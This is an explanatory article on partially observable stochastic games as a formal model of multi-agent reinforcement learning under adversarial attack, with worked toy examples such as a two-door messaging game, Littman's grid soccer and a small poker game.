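# Partially observable stochastic games as a model of multi-agent reinforcement learning under attack

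## Background: learning by reward, hidden information and attacks on trained agents

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act at the same time in a shared world. Each sees only part of that world and collects its own reward. The model comes from game theory and the study of planning under uncertainty, but security researchers also use it to describe what can go wrong when someone tries to make a learning machine fail. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of such attacks, lists defending computer systems, managing power networks and driving vehicles among the problems that researchers now tackle with software that learns by trial and error. That software shares its world with other parties, some of whom may want it to do badly.

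### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, a program that chooses actions, by scoring what happens instead of showing it the correct answers. The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. For example, an MDP can describe a driver on a long motorway with a working fuel gauge.

The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, here the fuel level and the car's position. At each filling station the driver picks an *action*: stop, or drive on. A *transition function* $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It deals in probabilities because traffic and headwind affect how much fuel the next stretch burns. A *reward function* $R(s, a)$ puts a number on each step, say −10 for the ten minutes lost at a pump and −200 for running dry. Last comes the *discount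 factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). At $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only the next reward. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, as in the oldest version of the game model.

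The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the past adds nothing to any prediction of the future. For example, a driver with a quarter of a tank left does not need to recall how the rest was used. A *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can therefore depend on the current state alone.

Somebody who knows $T$ and $R$ can compute the best policy for a small MDP by working backwards from later steps to earlier ones. Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody has written $T$ and $R$ down. In Q-learning, for instance, the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$, each a guess at the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After every step it blends the old entry with what it has just seen:

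$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast old estimates give way to new ones. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, because no table could hold an entry for every possible camera image.

### Hidden information

Few agents can reliably measure everything that matters. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of *observations* and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation instead of the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which calls for a different move.

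One observation is therefore not enough to act on, and the agent has to use its *history*, everything it has seen and done so far. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are over a million after ten steps. A single agent can instead use a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state given the history. As Murphy notes, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the best policy, so an agent that knows its belief can forget the history that produced it.

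In a standard teaching example, a parent decides whether to feed a baby. Hunger is the hidden state and crying is the observation. Suppose the parent, going by the clock, puts the chance of hunger at 30%, and that a hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a fed one 10%. The probability of "hungry and crying" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and that of "fed and crying" is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If the baby cries, the parent should raise the chance of hunger to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. If the baby is silent, the parent should lower it to about 9%.

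The calculation depends on the crying rates, which an older brother could change. Say he has learned that crying brings a parent into the room, and he pokes the baby so often that it cries half the time even when fed. A cry now means hunger with probability 0.24 / 0.59, about 41%. A parent who keeps using the old rates will feed a full baby. This happens because the observation now depends on another person's policy, and a POMDP can represent that person only as a fixed feature of the environment.

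### Several learners in one world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents that act in the same environment. Researchers classify these problems by how the agents' rewards are related. In a *cooperative* problem, all agents share one reward. For example, a fleet of warehouse robots might be rewarded for the total number of parcels it delivers. In a *competitive* problem, one agent's gain means a loss for another. The purest case is the zero-sum game, in which the two sides' rewards always add up to zero. *Mixed* problems combine cooperation and competition. Standen and colleagues give the example of two teams that play a zero-sum game against each other, while the members of each team share a reward.

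These labels describe the actual rewards, which may differ from the ones the designers intended. If an outsider takes control of one warehouse robot, the fleet's cooperative problem becomes a mixed one, but the other robots still use policies they learned before the change.

Cooperating agents that each see only part of the world also benefit from communicating. For example, a robot that can see round a corner can tell another robot what is there. Many multi-agent systems learn their own message codes for this purpose. The receiving agent acts on the messages much as it acts on its sensor readings, so the channel is also useful to an attacker.

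### Attacks on trained agents

An *adversarial example* is an input that makes a neural network's output go badly wrong, often one that differs from an ordinary input by less than a person would notice. Researchers first studied this weakness in image recognition. Small changes to many parts of an input can add up to a large effect. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the total moves by 100, although no single pixel looks any different. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like a weighted sum for the same effect to occur.

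A policy that runs on a neural network has the same weakness. The attacker also has more to decide, because an agent receives a long sequence of observations while a classifier receives one picture. An early attack by Huang and colleagues, described in the survey by Standen and colleagues, altered the agent's observation at every time step. Later attacks degraded performance while altering far fewer steps, so the timing of an attack matters as well as its content. Adversarial training, which retrains the network on attacked inputs, helps against the attack used in the retraining but, according to the survey, does not generalise to other attacks on reinforcement learners.

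In a *training-time* attack, the adversary interferes with the learning itself, for example by corrupting the rewards, so that the finished policy is flawed. In an attack on a *trained agent*, which Standen and colleagues call an execution-time attack, the policy stays fixed while the adversary manipulates the situations the agent meets. Their survey covers only attacks on trained agents, and so do the following sections. A fixed policy is easier to study, for both its owner and an adversary, because any weakness they find will still be there later.

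Attacks also differ in what the adversary knows. A *white-box* adversary knows the internals of the victim's network, including the weights, and can calculate how changing the input will change the output. A *black-box* adversary lacks this knowledge and has to learn from the victim's behaviour. Standen and colleagues cite 25 works on white-box attacks and 21 on black-box attacks, with six counted in both groups, and a third group of four whose attacks use no information about the target. The balance between the first two groups affects how worried one should be, because an outsider will seldom have the weights of a deployed system. If attacks worked only with the weights, keeping them secret would be most of the defence.

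### From Shapley's games to a security survey

The game model is older than reinforcement learning. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described players who move through a series of states, where their joint choices determine the payoffs and the probability of each next state. According to Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, this was the first general dynamic model of a game, and Shapley proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state and no player gains by deviating. Shapley's games had two players with directly opposed interests and a chance of ending at each step. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* uses this chance of ending to distinguish them from later versions that can run forever. The chance of ending reduces the expected value of later payoffs, as the discount factor does in an MDP.

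*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model to people who build learning agents. Littman criticised the MDP for treating every other agent as a part of the environment with fixed behaviour, a view he called "solipsistic". The MDP also leaves out the value of being unpredictable, because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. In rock, paper, scissors, however, an opponent can beat any deterministic policy every time, and the best a player can do is choose each option with probability one third.

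Littman tested this on a toy version of two-player soccer, played on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning and two with minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the worst about the opponent's next move and can learn to randomise. In each pair, one policy learned against a random opponent and the other against a learner of the same kind. He then froze all four policies and trained a separate new challenger to beat each one.

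| Training method and partner | Won against a random player | Won against a hand-built player | Won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random partner | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, minimax-Q partner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random partner | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, Q-learning partner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The policy in the bottom row had the best record of the four against both standard opponents, but it did not win a single game against an opponent trained to exploit it. Littman attributed this largely to the fact that Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should in theory have broken even with their challengers. They fell short, which he took as a sign that a million steps of training had not been enough. The exact percentages deserve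 little weight because they come from one small game. But training an opponent to exploit a fixed policy is effectively an attack on a trained agent, and the results show that a good average record is poor evidence of how a policy will perform in the worst case.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman conceded that the line between training and testing was artificial. Some critics had asked why the agent should stop learning at all, since an agent that keeps adapting could fix its mistakes as opponents found them. He still thought it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. He had originally presented stochastic games as an extension of the MDP, but Shapley's paper came four years before MDPs appeared in 1957, so he now thought it fairer to call the MDP a stochastic game with only one player.

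Both players in the soccer game see the whole board. In the partially observable version, each player has only private observations. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) gave an exact algorithm for such games when they last a fixed number of steps. It combines the backward calculation that solves POMDPs with an old idea from game theory, discarding any strategy if some alternative does at least as well whatever the other players do. The algorithm can find an optimal solution if all the agents share the same payoffs. When their interests conflict, it only reduces the set of strategies to consider, since the best choice for one player still depends on what the others choose. The paper describes its experiments as "preliminary".

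The security literature came later and had different origins. When Standen and colleagues began their survey, existing reviews dealt mostly with single agents and tampered observations. They searched the proceedings of leading conferences from 2010 onwards, followed up citations, and narrowed 350 papers to 57. A journal version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), by the same three researchers, Standen, Kim and Szabo, proposes better ways to choose which agent and which message to attack. They report that their methods made attacks more effective in half of thirty test scenarios.

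The survey sorts attacks into five kinds. In three of them, the adversary tampers with the victim's actions, its observations, or the messages other agents have sent it. The other two involve no tampering. In *malicious communication*, the adversary sends messages of its own, and with *natural adversarial examples*, it uses ordinary actions to create a situation that the victim's policy handles badly, as the older brother did. Standen and colleagues claim that a POSG can express both of these and that single-agent models cannot. Does that claim hold when the model is written out in full? If so, can anyone use the model to compute a policy that withstands such an adversary?

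## The parts of a partially observable stochastic game

A POSG extends the MDP to several agents, each with its own actions, observations and rewards. Standen and colleagues define it as a list of seven parts,

$$(I,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; \{\Omega_i\},\; O,\; \{R_i\})$$

where the subscript $i$ marks whatever belongs to one particular agent. Two robots that share a warehouse can illustrate all seven.

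$I$ is the set of agents, here the two robots. $S$ is the set of states. Each state consists of the robots' positions, battery levels and the parcels still on the shelves. $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The robots choose their actions simultaneously, and the *joint action* $a = (a_1, a_2)$ lists both choices. Each robot has five possible moves, so there are 25 joint actions.

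The transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends on the joint action because one robot's move can determine the result of the other's, for example when both head for a gap wide enough for only one.

$\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and the observation function $O$ gives the probability of each combination of the agents' observations. The function is joint because the agents' errors may be correlated. Suppose two robots' cameras each fail on 10% of steps. If the failures are independent, both cameras fail at once on 1% of steps, but if dust in the air causes the failures, both could fail at once on as many as 10%. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) keeps the function joint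 because such correlated noise is common.

Finally, $R_i(s, a)$ is the reward of agent $i$. Because each agent has its own reward function, the game can include an adversary. If one robot's reward becomes the negative of the other's, the warehouse example models sabotage, and the other six parts stay the same.

The list leaves out how the game starts and how heavily to weight later rewards, both of which are needed for any calculation. Hansen and colleagues add an initial distribution $b_0$, which gives the probability of each state at the start. Garrido-Merchán adds both $b_0$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), the paper on a widely known library of multi-agent environments, names a single starting state instead of a distribution.

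### One time step

A step begins with the world in some state $s$, which the agents may not know. Each agent picks an action using only what it has seen and done so far, without seeing what the others are picking. The state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state. The world then moves to a new state $s'$, and each agent receives its own observation.

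*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) defines the model so that an agent learns its reward only if its observations reveal it. The paper gives the example of a thief who has stolen a wallet but not yet looked inside. A victim in such a game can steadily lose reward without any sign of it.

The *history* of agent $i$ at time $t$ is the sequence

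$$h_i^t = (o_i^0,\, a_i^0,\, o_i^1,\, a_i^1,\, \dots,\, a_i^{t-1},\, o_i^t)$$

of its own observations and its own actions. A policy $\pi_i$ assigns to each possible history a probability for each action in $A_i$. It cannot depend on the state or on anyone else's history, except through whatever traces of them have reached the agent's observations.

The agent's aim is to maximise its expected discounted return,

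$$J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any randomness in the policies. All $n$ policies appear on the left-hand side because the other agents' actions affect both the rewards and the next state. A policy's value is therefore defined only when the other agents' policies are specified. Hansen and colleagues use an undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, which is the same formula with $\gamma = 1$.

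### The two-door game

The following game is small enough to solve by hand. A prize lies behind door L or door R, each with probability 1/2. At step one, a sender sees where the prize is and sends the message L or R. At step two, a receiver gets the message and a reading from its own sensor, which is right with probability 0.7, then picks a door. The reward is 1 for the correct door and 0 otherwise. In the cooperative version, both agents receive this reward.

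The table writes the game out as a full POSG, with $d$ standing for the prize's door.

| Part | In the two-door game |
|---|---|
| Agents | Sender and receiver |
| States | Start; $(d, 1)$ and $(d, 2)$ for each door $d$, where the number is the step; end |
| Actions | L or R, for both agents |
| Transitions | From start to $(L,1)$ or $(R,1)$ with probability 1/2 each; from $(d,1)$ to $(d,2)$; from $(d,2)$ to end |
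| Observation sets | Sender: L, R or blank. Receiver: blank, or a pair made up of a message and a reading |
| Observation function | On arrival in $(d,1)$, the sender sees $d$ and the receiver sees a blank. On arrival in $(d,2)$, the receiver sees the sender's last action and a reading that equals $d$ with probability 0.7, and the sender sees a blank |
| Rewards | In $(d,2)$, 1 to both agents if the receiver's action is $d$; 0 in every other case |

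No agent acts in the start state, which exists only to place the prize and show it to the sender. Both agents then act at each of the two steps, because agents in a POSG act simultaneously. The receiver's action at step one and the sender's action at step two have no effect. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected return is the probability that the receiver picks the right door.

The sender has four deterministic policies: report the door it sees, report the other door, always send L, or always send R. The receiver chooses a door for each of the four combinations of message and reading, so it has $2^4 = 16$ deterministic policies. If the sender reports the truth and the receiver follows the message, the return is 1.0. If the receiver follows its sensor instead, the return is 0.7 whatever the sender does. A receiver that always picks the same door gets 0.5. A truthful sender therefore adds 0.3 to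 the return of a receiver that would otherwise use its sensor, all of it from the 30% of games in which the message and the reading disagree.

The game also shows why an agent in a POSG cannot rely on the kind of belief that works for a single agent. Suppose the message is L and the sensor reads R. If the sender always reports the truth, the prize is certainly behind L. If the sender always sends L, the message carries no information and the probability that the prize is behind L is 0.3. The receiver cannot tell from the table which probability to use, because it depends on the sender's policy, which is not part of the game.

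Longer games make this worse. To predict what another agent will do next, an agent needs to estimate that agent's history as well as the state, and the other agent may be making the same kind of estimate about it. According to Garrido-Merchán, in general no finite summary of an agent's history contains everything the agent needs.

### When the observations arrive

Authors define most of the tuple the same way but differ on the inputs to the observation function. Standen and colleagues use the state before the move and the joint action, which are also the inputs to the transition function. Garrido-Merchán uses the state after the move. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021), which applies the model to learning agents with imperfect perception, observations depend only on the current state.

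| Source | What an observation depends on |
|---|---|
| Standen and colleagues | Old state and joint action |
| Garrido-Merchán | New state and joint action |
| Kovařík and colleagues | Old state, joint action and new state |
| Hansen and colleagues | Old state, joint action and new state, with the observations and the new state drawn together |
| Terry and colleagues | One state and the agent's own action |
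| *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* | Current state only |

In the two-door game, the prize never moves once placed, so it is behind the same door in the old and new states. Suppose instead that it switches doors with probability 0.2 between the two steps. If the sensor measures the new state, a receiver that relies on it still wins 70% of the time. If the sensor measures the old state, the prize may have since moved, and the receiver wins with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The choice of convention matters for security because a receiver that stops trusting the sender has only the sensor to rely on.

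The first step can cause a larger discrepancy. In the order that Hansen and colleagues describe, agents choose an action and then receive an observation, so, read literally, every agent chooses its first action without an observation. In the two-door game, the sender then cannot report the door because it has not yet seen it, and the best return drops from 1.0 to 0.7. Garrido-Merchán begins each history with an observation $o_i^0$, but his observation function produces observations only after a joint action, so something else has to supply the first one. Kovařík and colleagues solve the problem with an initial state in which nobody acts. Leaving that state generates a first observation for every player, and the start state in the table above serves the same purpose.

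None of these choices limits what a POSG can express, as long as the modeller can add states or steps. If observations depend on the new state, the modeller can give agents information about the old state by storing a copy of it in the new one. If observations depend on the old state, the modeller can insert an idle step after each real one, in which actions do nothing and agents learn about the state they have just reached. But a reader who takes a definition from one paper and numbers from another can easily give an agent information one step too early or too late.

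### Familiar models as special cases

Several models from the previous section are restricted POSGs. A POSG with only one agent is a POMDP. For example, removing the sender from the two-door game leaves a receiver with an unreliable sensor, and the best it can do is 0.7.

If every agent observes the full state, the POSG becomes a stochastic game like the one Littman used for his soccer experiments. In that version of the two-door game, the receiver sees the prize and wins every time. It can still receive the sender's message, but it learns nothing new about the door from it.

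If all agents share one reward, as in the cooperative two-door game, the POSG is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a Dec-POMDP and a POSG with a common reward are the same object. Researchers who plan for teams of machines call it a Dec-POMDP and look for the best joint policy, while game theorists call it a POSG and look for equilibria, sets of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. A best joint policy always exists for a finite game with a shared reward. When the rewards differ, what is best for one agent may be bad for another, so "the best joint policy" has no clear meaning. This is why Hansen and colleagues' algorithm finds an optimal solution only in the shared-reward case.

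A Dec-POMDP requires all agents to share a reward, and a stochastic game requires them all to observe the full state. Neither restriction implies the other, and a model that satisfies both is called a multi-agent MDP.

Private information remains a difficulty even when agents share a reward. Garrido-Merchán shows this with a problem that resembles the two-door game but has two receivers and no sender. Two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A central planner that saw both signals and sent the rescuers in together would score 6.0 on average.

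The rescuers cannot see each other's signals, so if each follows its own, they split up 32% of the time. If the penalty for splitting up is 2, following the signals is still the best policy and scores 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals scores −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore what they see and always enter the same fixed door, which scores 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, and only the penalty for acting on different information changes.

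If one rescuer could tell the other its signal, both could enter the door that signal indicated. They would never split up, and they would score 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, as much as the central planner.

### A message is an action that another agent observes

The POSG has no separate part for communication and does not need one. Standen and colleagues note, in their discussion of stochastic games, that the set of joint actions may include communication actions. In the two-door game, the sender's action leaves the prize where it is, and its only effect is on what the receiver observes. When the prize is behind door $d$ and the sender's action is $a_s$, the receiver gets message $m$ and reading $z$ with probability

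$$P(m, z) = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if } m = a_s \text{ and } z = d \\ 0.3 & \text{if } m = a_s \text{ and } z \neq d \\ 0 & \text{if } m \neq a_s \end{cases}$$

The formula describes a perfect channel, in which the message that arrives is always the one the sender chose. A worse channel can be described by changing only the numbers. If the channel garbles 10% of messages, turning L into R or R into L, a receiver that follows a truthful sender wins 90% of the time. Using the sensor as well doesn't raise that rate, because when the two disagree, the message is still more likely to be right. The sensor is more reliable than the message only when the channel garbles more than 30% of messages.

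Under some of the definitions in the table of conventions, a message can reach another agent only through the state. Terry and colleagues, for example, let an agent's observation depend only on a state and the agent's own action. The transition function therefore has to record the message in the state, and the receiver's observation depends on that record. In the two-door game, the two states at step two become four, one for each combination of door and message.

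An agent may also need to move and send a message at the same time. Terry and colleagues handled this when they added the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, in which simple agents move and communicate, to their library. They made each combination of a movement and a message a single action, so an agent with five moves and ten messages would have fifty actions.

The model gives messages no meaning. Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, assume the same about all observations. A player who observes "Ugh!" can conclude only that the game is in one of the situations that produce that observation. Likewise, the receiver learns from the message L that the sender chose the action L. It can infer something about the door only if it knows, or has learned, when the sender chooses L. A sender and a receiver who both use L to mean "right" and R to mean "left" also win every game.

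### Game trees

Game theorists usually describe the same situations with an *extensive-form game*, which is a tree. Each node where the tree branches belongs to one player or to chance, and each branch is an action or a chance outcome. Each complete path through the tree ends with a payoff for every player. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and the player must use the same rule for choosing an action at every node in it.

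In the two-door game, chance picks the prize's door, the sender picks a message, chance picks the sensor reading, and the receiver picks a door. Each step has two outcomes, so the game tree has sixteen endings. The receiver chooses at eight nodes but sees only the message and the reading, so these nodes form four information sets, each with one node for each door the prize could be behind. If the message never arrived, the receiver would have only two information sets, one for each reading, with four nodes in each. Garrido-Merchán describes a communication channel as a device for splitting information sets. In his smallest example, a player who has to guess a coin toss scores 0.5 on average without seeing the coin and 1 when told how it landed.

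A tree can also represent simultaneous moves if the players move in some fixed order and the information sets hide each move from the players who come after it. Conversely, a POSG can represent turn-taking if the state records whose turn it is and the other agents' actions have no effect. Garrido-Merchán says that both translations preserve the value of every set of policies.

Kovařík and colleagues show that every POSG can be unrolled into a tree, and that a POSG can be recovered from a tree exactly when its players never forget what they knew and can track how much time has passed. Trees without these two properties are also allowed, so the extensive form is slightly more general. An analyst might want a forgetful player to simplify a very large game, for example. However, Kovařík and colleagues point out that no real-world game against people can force its players to forget or stop them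 from tracking time.

Each node in the tree also identifies the complete sequence of moves that led to it, so the tree suits algorithms that calculate how much a player would have gained by choosing differently at a particular point. A POSG keeps only the current state, so different paths to the same state share one entry, which makes the POSG much more compact. For a robot circling a warehouse, the POSG needs only one state for each distinct situation, while the tree grows with every lap.

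The information sets in a standard tree record what a player knows when it is about to act, but not when the player learned it. Kovarik and Lisy compare a literal reading of the tree to a player who waits outside the room until her turn, hears a referee summarize the game so far, makes her move and leaves again. A POSG preserves the timing because it delivers an observation at every step, including those at which an agent has nothing to do. This timing can matter a great deal in an attack, since a victim warned three steps before it has to act is better off than one warned at the last moment, if it can use the extra time to prepare.

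### Public and private observations

Kovařík and colleagues propose a *factored-observation stochastic game*, which splits each agent's observation into a private part that only that agent sees and a public part that everyone sees and knows everyone else sees. The model also specifies which agents act in each state, so the others do not need to choose a dummy action.

The distinction matters because two people can know the same thing without being able to rely on each other's knowledge of it. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a traveller knows that a friend would gladly collect him from the airport, and the friend knows that he would like the lift. If they have never talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. If they had agreed on it aloud, each would know that the other knew.

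In the two-door game, the message is public between the two agents, assuming the sender knows the channel is reliable. The sensor reading is private to the receiver. Once the message L is sent, both agents can ignore every situation in which the message was R, and each knows that the other can too. This splits the game into two smaller ones. The reduction is trivial here, but the face-up cards on the table in poker divide an enormous game in the same way. Kovařík and colleagues credit this kind of decomposition with breakthroughs in poker and in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

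A plain POSG can include the same public information in each agent's private observation, but it doesn't label that information as public. Anyone who needs to know what is public has to infer it from the observation function. Inferring it from a standard game tree can be impossible, because, as Kovařík and colleagues show, two games with different public information can have the same tree. They also applied the best existing reconstruction method to one sequence of play in limit Texas hold 'em, where they expected twelve distinct public situations. The method recovered five, which did not match the rounds of the game.

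The labels do not change how anybody should play. Removing them leaves a POSG with the same information, choices and outcomes for each player. The factored version is therefore more convenient for certain algorithms, but a POSG can represent every conflict that it can.

### One agent at a time

Terry and colleagues built PettingZoo as a shared interface for multi-agent learning, so that any learning program could run in any environment. Most earlier interfaces followed the POSG, in which, as they put it, all agents "step together, observe together, and are rewarded together". They concluded that this poorly described how game software runs, and based their interface on a turn-by-turn model that they call the *Agent Environment Cycle game*.

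In this model, one agent at a time receives an observation and acts. A rule then determines, possibly at random, who goes next. The environment takes turns as an extra participant, and random events happen on its turns. Rewards can arrive after any turn, so the record shows whose move produced each one. In the two-door game, neither agent would submit a dummy action, because each would act only on its own turn. The environment would place the prize, the sender would look and send a message, the environment would produce a sensor reading, and the receiver would choose.

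Terry and colleagues' first complaint about interfaces based on the POSG is that they require dummy actions. In chess, the waiting player has to keep submitting moves that do nothing. The second complaint is about agents that die or appear during a game. The interface passes lists with one entry per agent, so the learning program has to handle changes in their length.

The third complaint is that each agent receives only a total reward per step, even when the reward comes from several sources. Terry and colleagues found that this had hidden a bug in a popular environment called *pursuit*. Eight pursuers, each seeing a seven-by-seven patch of a grid, try to surround thirty evaders that move at random. A pursuer earns 5 for helping to surround an evader. But the software checked for captures only after the evaders had moved, so a pursuer could act correctly and still lose the reward because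 an evader happened to step away. Swapping two lines of code fixed the bug, and average reward rose by 22% with one learning algorithm and 16% with another.

Their fourth complaint is about conflicts between moves. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to step onto the same square. In the model they move simultaneously, but ordinary software processes one move first. If Alice's move always comes first because of where her name is in a list, she always gets the square, and Bob's move is based on an observation that is out of date by the time the software processes it. The agents' learning algorithms will adapt to this accidental order as if it were part of the game. Terry and colleagues found a fault of this kind in published code for studying how agents share resources.

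These are good reasons for programmers to prefer the turn-by-turn interface, but they are not evidence of a gap in the POSG as a mathematical model. Terry and colleagues prove that every POSG has an equivalent turn-by-turn game and that every turn-by-turn game has an equivalent POSG. The *pursuit* experiment measures the benefit of removing a source of random reward from one environment. Someone using a POSG-style interface who noticed the problem could have made the same correction. It is plausible that a turn-by-turn interface would have prevented the fault, but the experiment does not test this.

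In the equivalence proof, the turn-by-turn game takes $N + 1$ turns to reproduce one step of a POSG with $N$ agents. The agents submit their actions one after another, the game stores them in a queue, and the environment then carries them all out together. While the queue is filling, the observation functions ignore its contents, so no agent can see what the earlier ones have chosen. If agents could see earlier choices, the last to move could win every round of rock, paper, scissors. An adversary that moved after its victim would have the same advantage, and an experiment that allowed this would make the attack look stronger than it is in the simultaneous game.

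## How learning agents fit into the game

The definition of a POSG specifies the world, what each agent can see and do, and what earns each agent a reward. It does not include the agents' policies or the procedures, such as learning, that produce them. Murphy notes that game theorists usually take the rules as known and calculate strategies from them, whereas researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning usually assume that the agents have to discover the rules by playing.

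A training run consists of many episodes, each of which is one play of the game. If $\pi_i^k$ is agent $i$'s policy in episode $k$ and $D_i^k$ is the data it collects there, a learning rule $U_i$ produces the policy for the next episode:

$$\pi_i^{k+1} = U_i(\pi_i^k,\, D_i^k)$$

An agent can react to events without learning in this sense. A warehouse robot that turns around at a blocked aisle may be following a policy that has not changed for months. The policy assigns an action to every history, and the blockage is part of the robot's history.

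One can also treat the whole training run as a single long game, in which a history covers every episode so far. The learning rule is then a policy, since it determines the agent's next action from everything the agent has seen.

### Fixed opponents as part of the environment

Suppose every agent except agent $i$ has stopped learning. Agent $i$ still cannot see what the others have seen, but their behaviour is now a fixed function of their histories. Agent $i$ can therefore treat them as part of its environment.

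Let the extended state be $x = (s, h_{-i})$, where $h_{-i}$ lists the histories of all the other agents. Given $x$, each other agent $j$ picks action $a_j$ with probability $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$. These choices are independent of one another, because each agent uses only its own history. The transition function then gives the probability of the next state, and the observation function gives the probability of what everybody sees. Multiplying these together gives

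$$P(x', o_i' \mid x, a_i) = \Bigl[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)\Bigr]\; T(s, a, s')\; O(o' \mid s, a, s')$$

where $x' = (s', h'_{-i})$ and each new history $h_j'$ is the old one followed by $a_j$ and $o_j'$. The formula needs no sum over the other agents' actions, because the new histories record what those actions were. Agent $i$'s reward does need one:

$$\tilde{R}_i(x, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)\Bigr] R_i(s, a)$$

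Only $a_i$ is left to choose, so this is a single-agent POMDP with a larger hidden state. Agent $i$ can keep a belief over $x$, update it by Bayes' rule, and find a policy that is optimal against these opponents.

In the two-door game, for example, suppose the sender reports the true door with probability $q$ and the other door otherwise. If the message is L and the sensor reads R, the probability that the prize is behind L is

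$$\frac{0.3\,q}{0.3\,q + 0.7\,(1-q)}$$

This is 79% at $q = 0.9$, so the receiver should follow the message, but 30% at $q = 0.5$, so it should follow its sensor instead. At $q = 0.7$ the message and the sensor are equally reliable, and the receiver can follow either. If $q$ is below 0.3, the receiver should do the opposite of what the message indicates. The receiver's highest achievable probability of winning is therefore $\max(q,\, 0.7,\, 1-q)$.

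The reduction makes the extended state large, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. The state shrinks if the opponent's memory is short. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (Chang, Erera and White, 2014) assumes that one agent acts only on its last few steps, and shows that the other agent then needs a belief only over what the first currently remembers. The state can also shrink if most of what the other agents do is irrelevant. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter, who needs to know when the food will be ready but not how the cook prepares it. The paper proves that an agent can replace the full model with a smaller one that keeps only the other agents' influence on it, without losing any reward.

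The opponent's policy does not have to be known exactly. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) covers an opponent that secretly picks one of several fixed-memory strategies by adding the hidden choice to the state. Suppose a sender is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and the receiver learns after each round where the prize was. In the first round, the message is useless and the receiver wins 70% of the time. From the second round on, the receiver knows which sender it has and wins every time.

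An adversary with a fixed policy can therefore always become part of a single-agent model, but this does not determine which attacks such models can describe, as the next section explains.

### An opponent in eight-card poker

*Best-response play in partially observable card games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis) applies the reduction to a small poker game. A dealer and a gambler each have two coins, put one in the pot, and get one card from a deck numbered 1 to 8. The gambler can bet the remaining coin or pass. If the gambler bets, the dealer folds or calls. If the gambler passes, the dealer may bet, and the gambler then folds or calls. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

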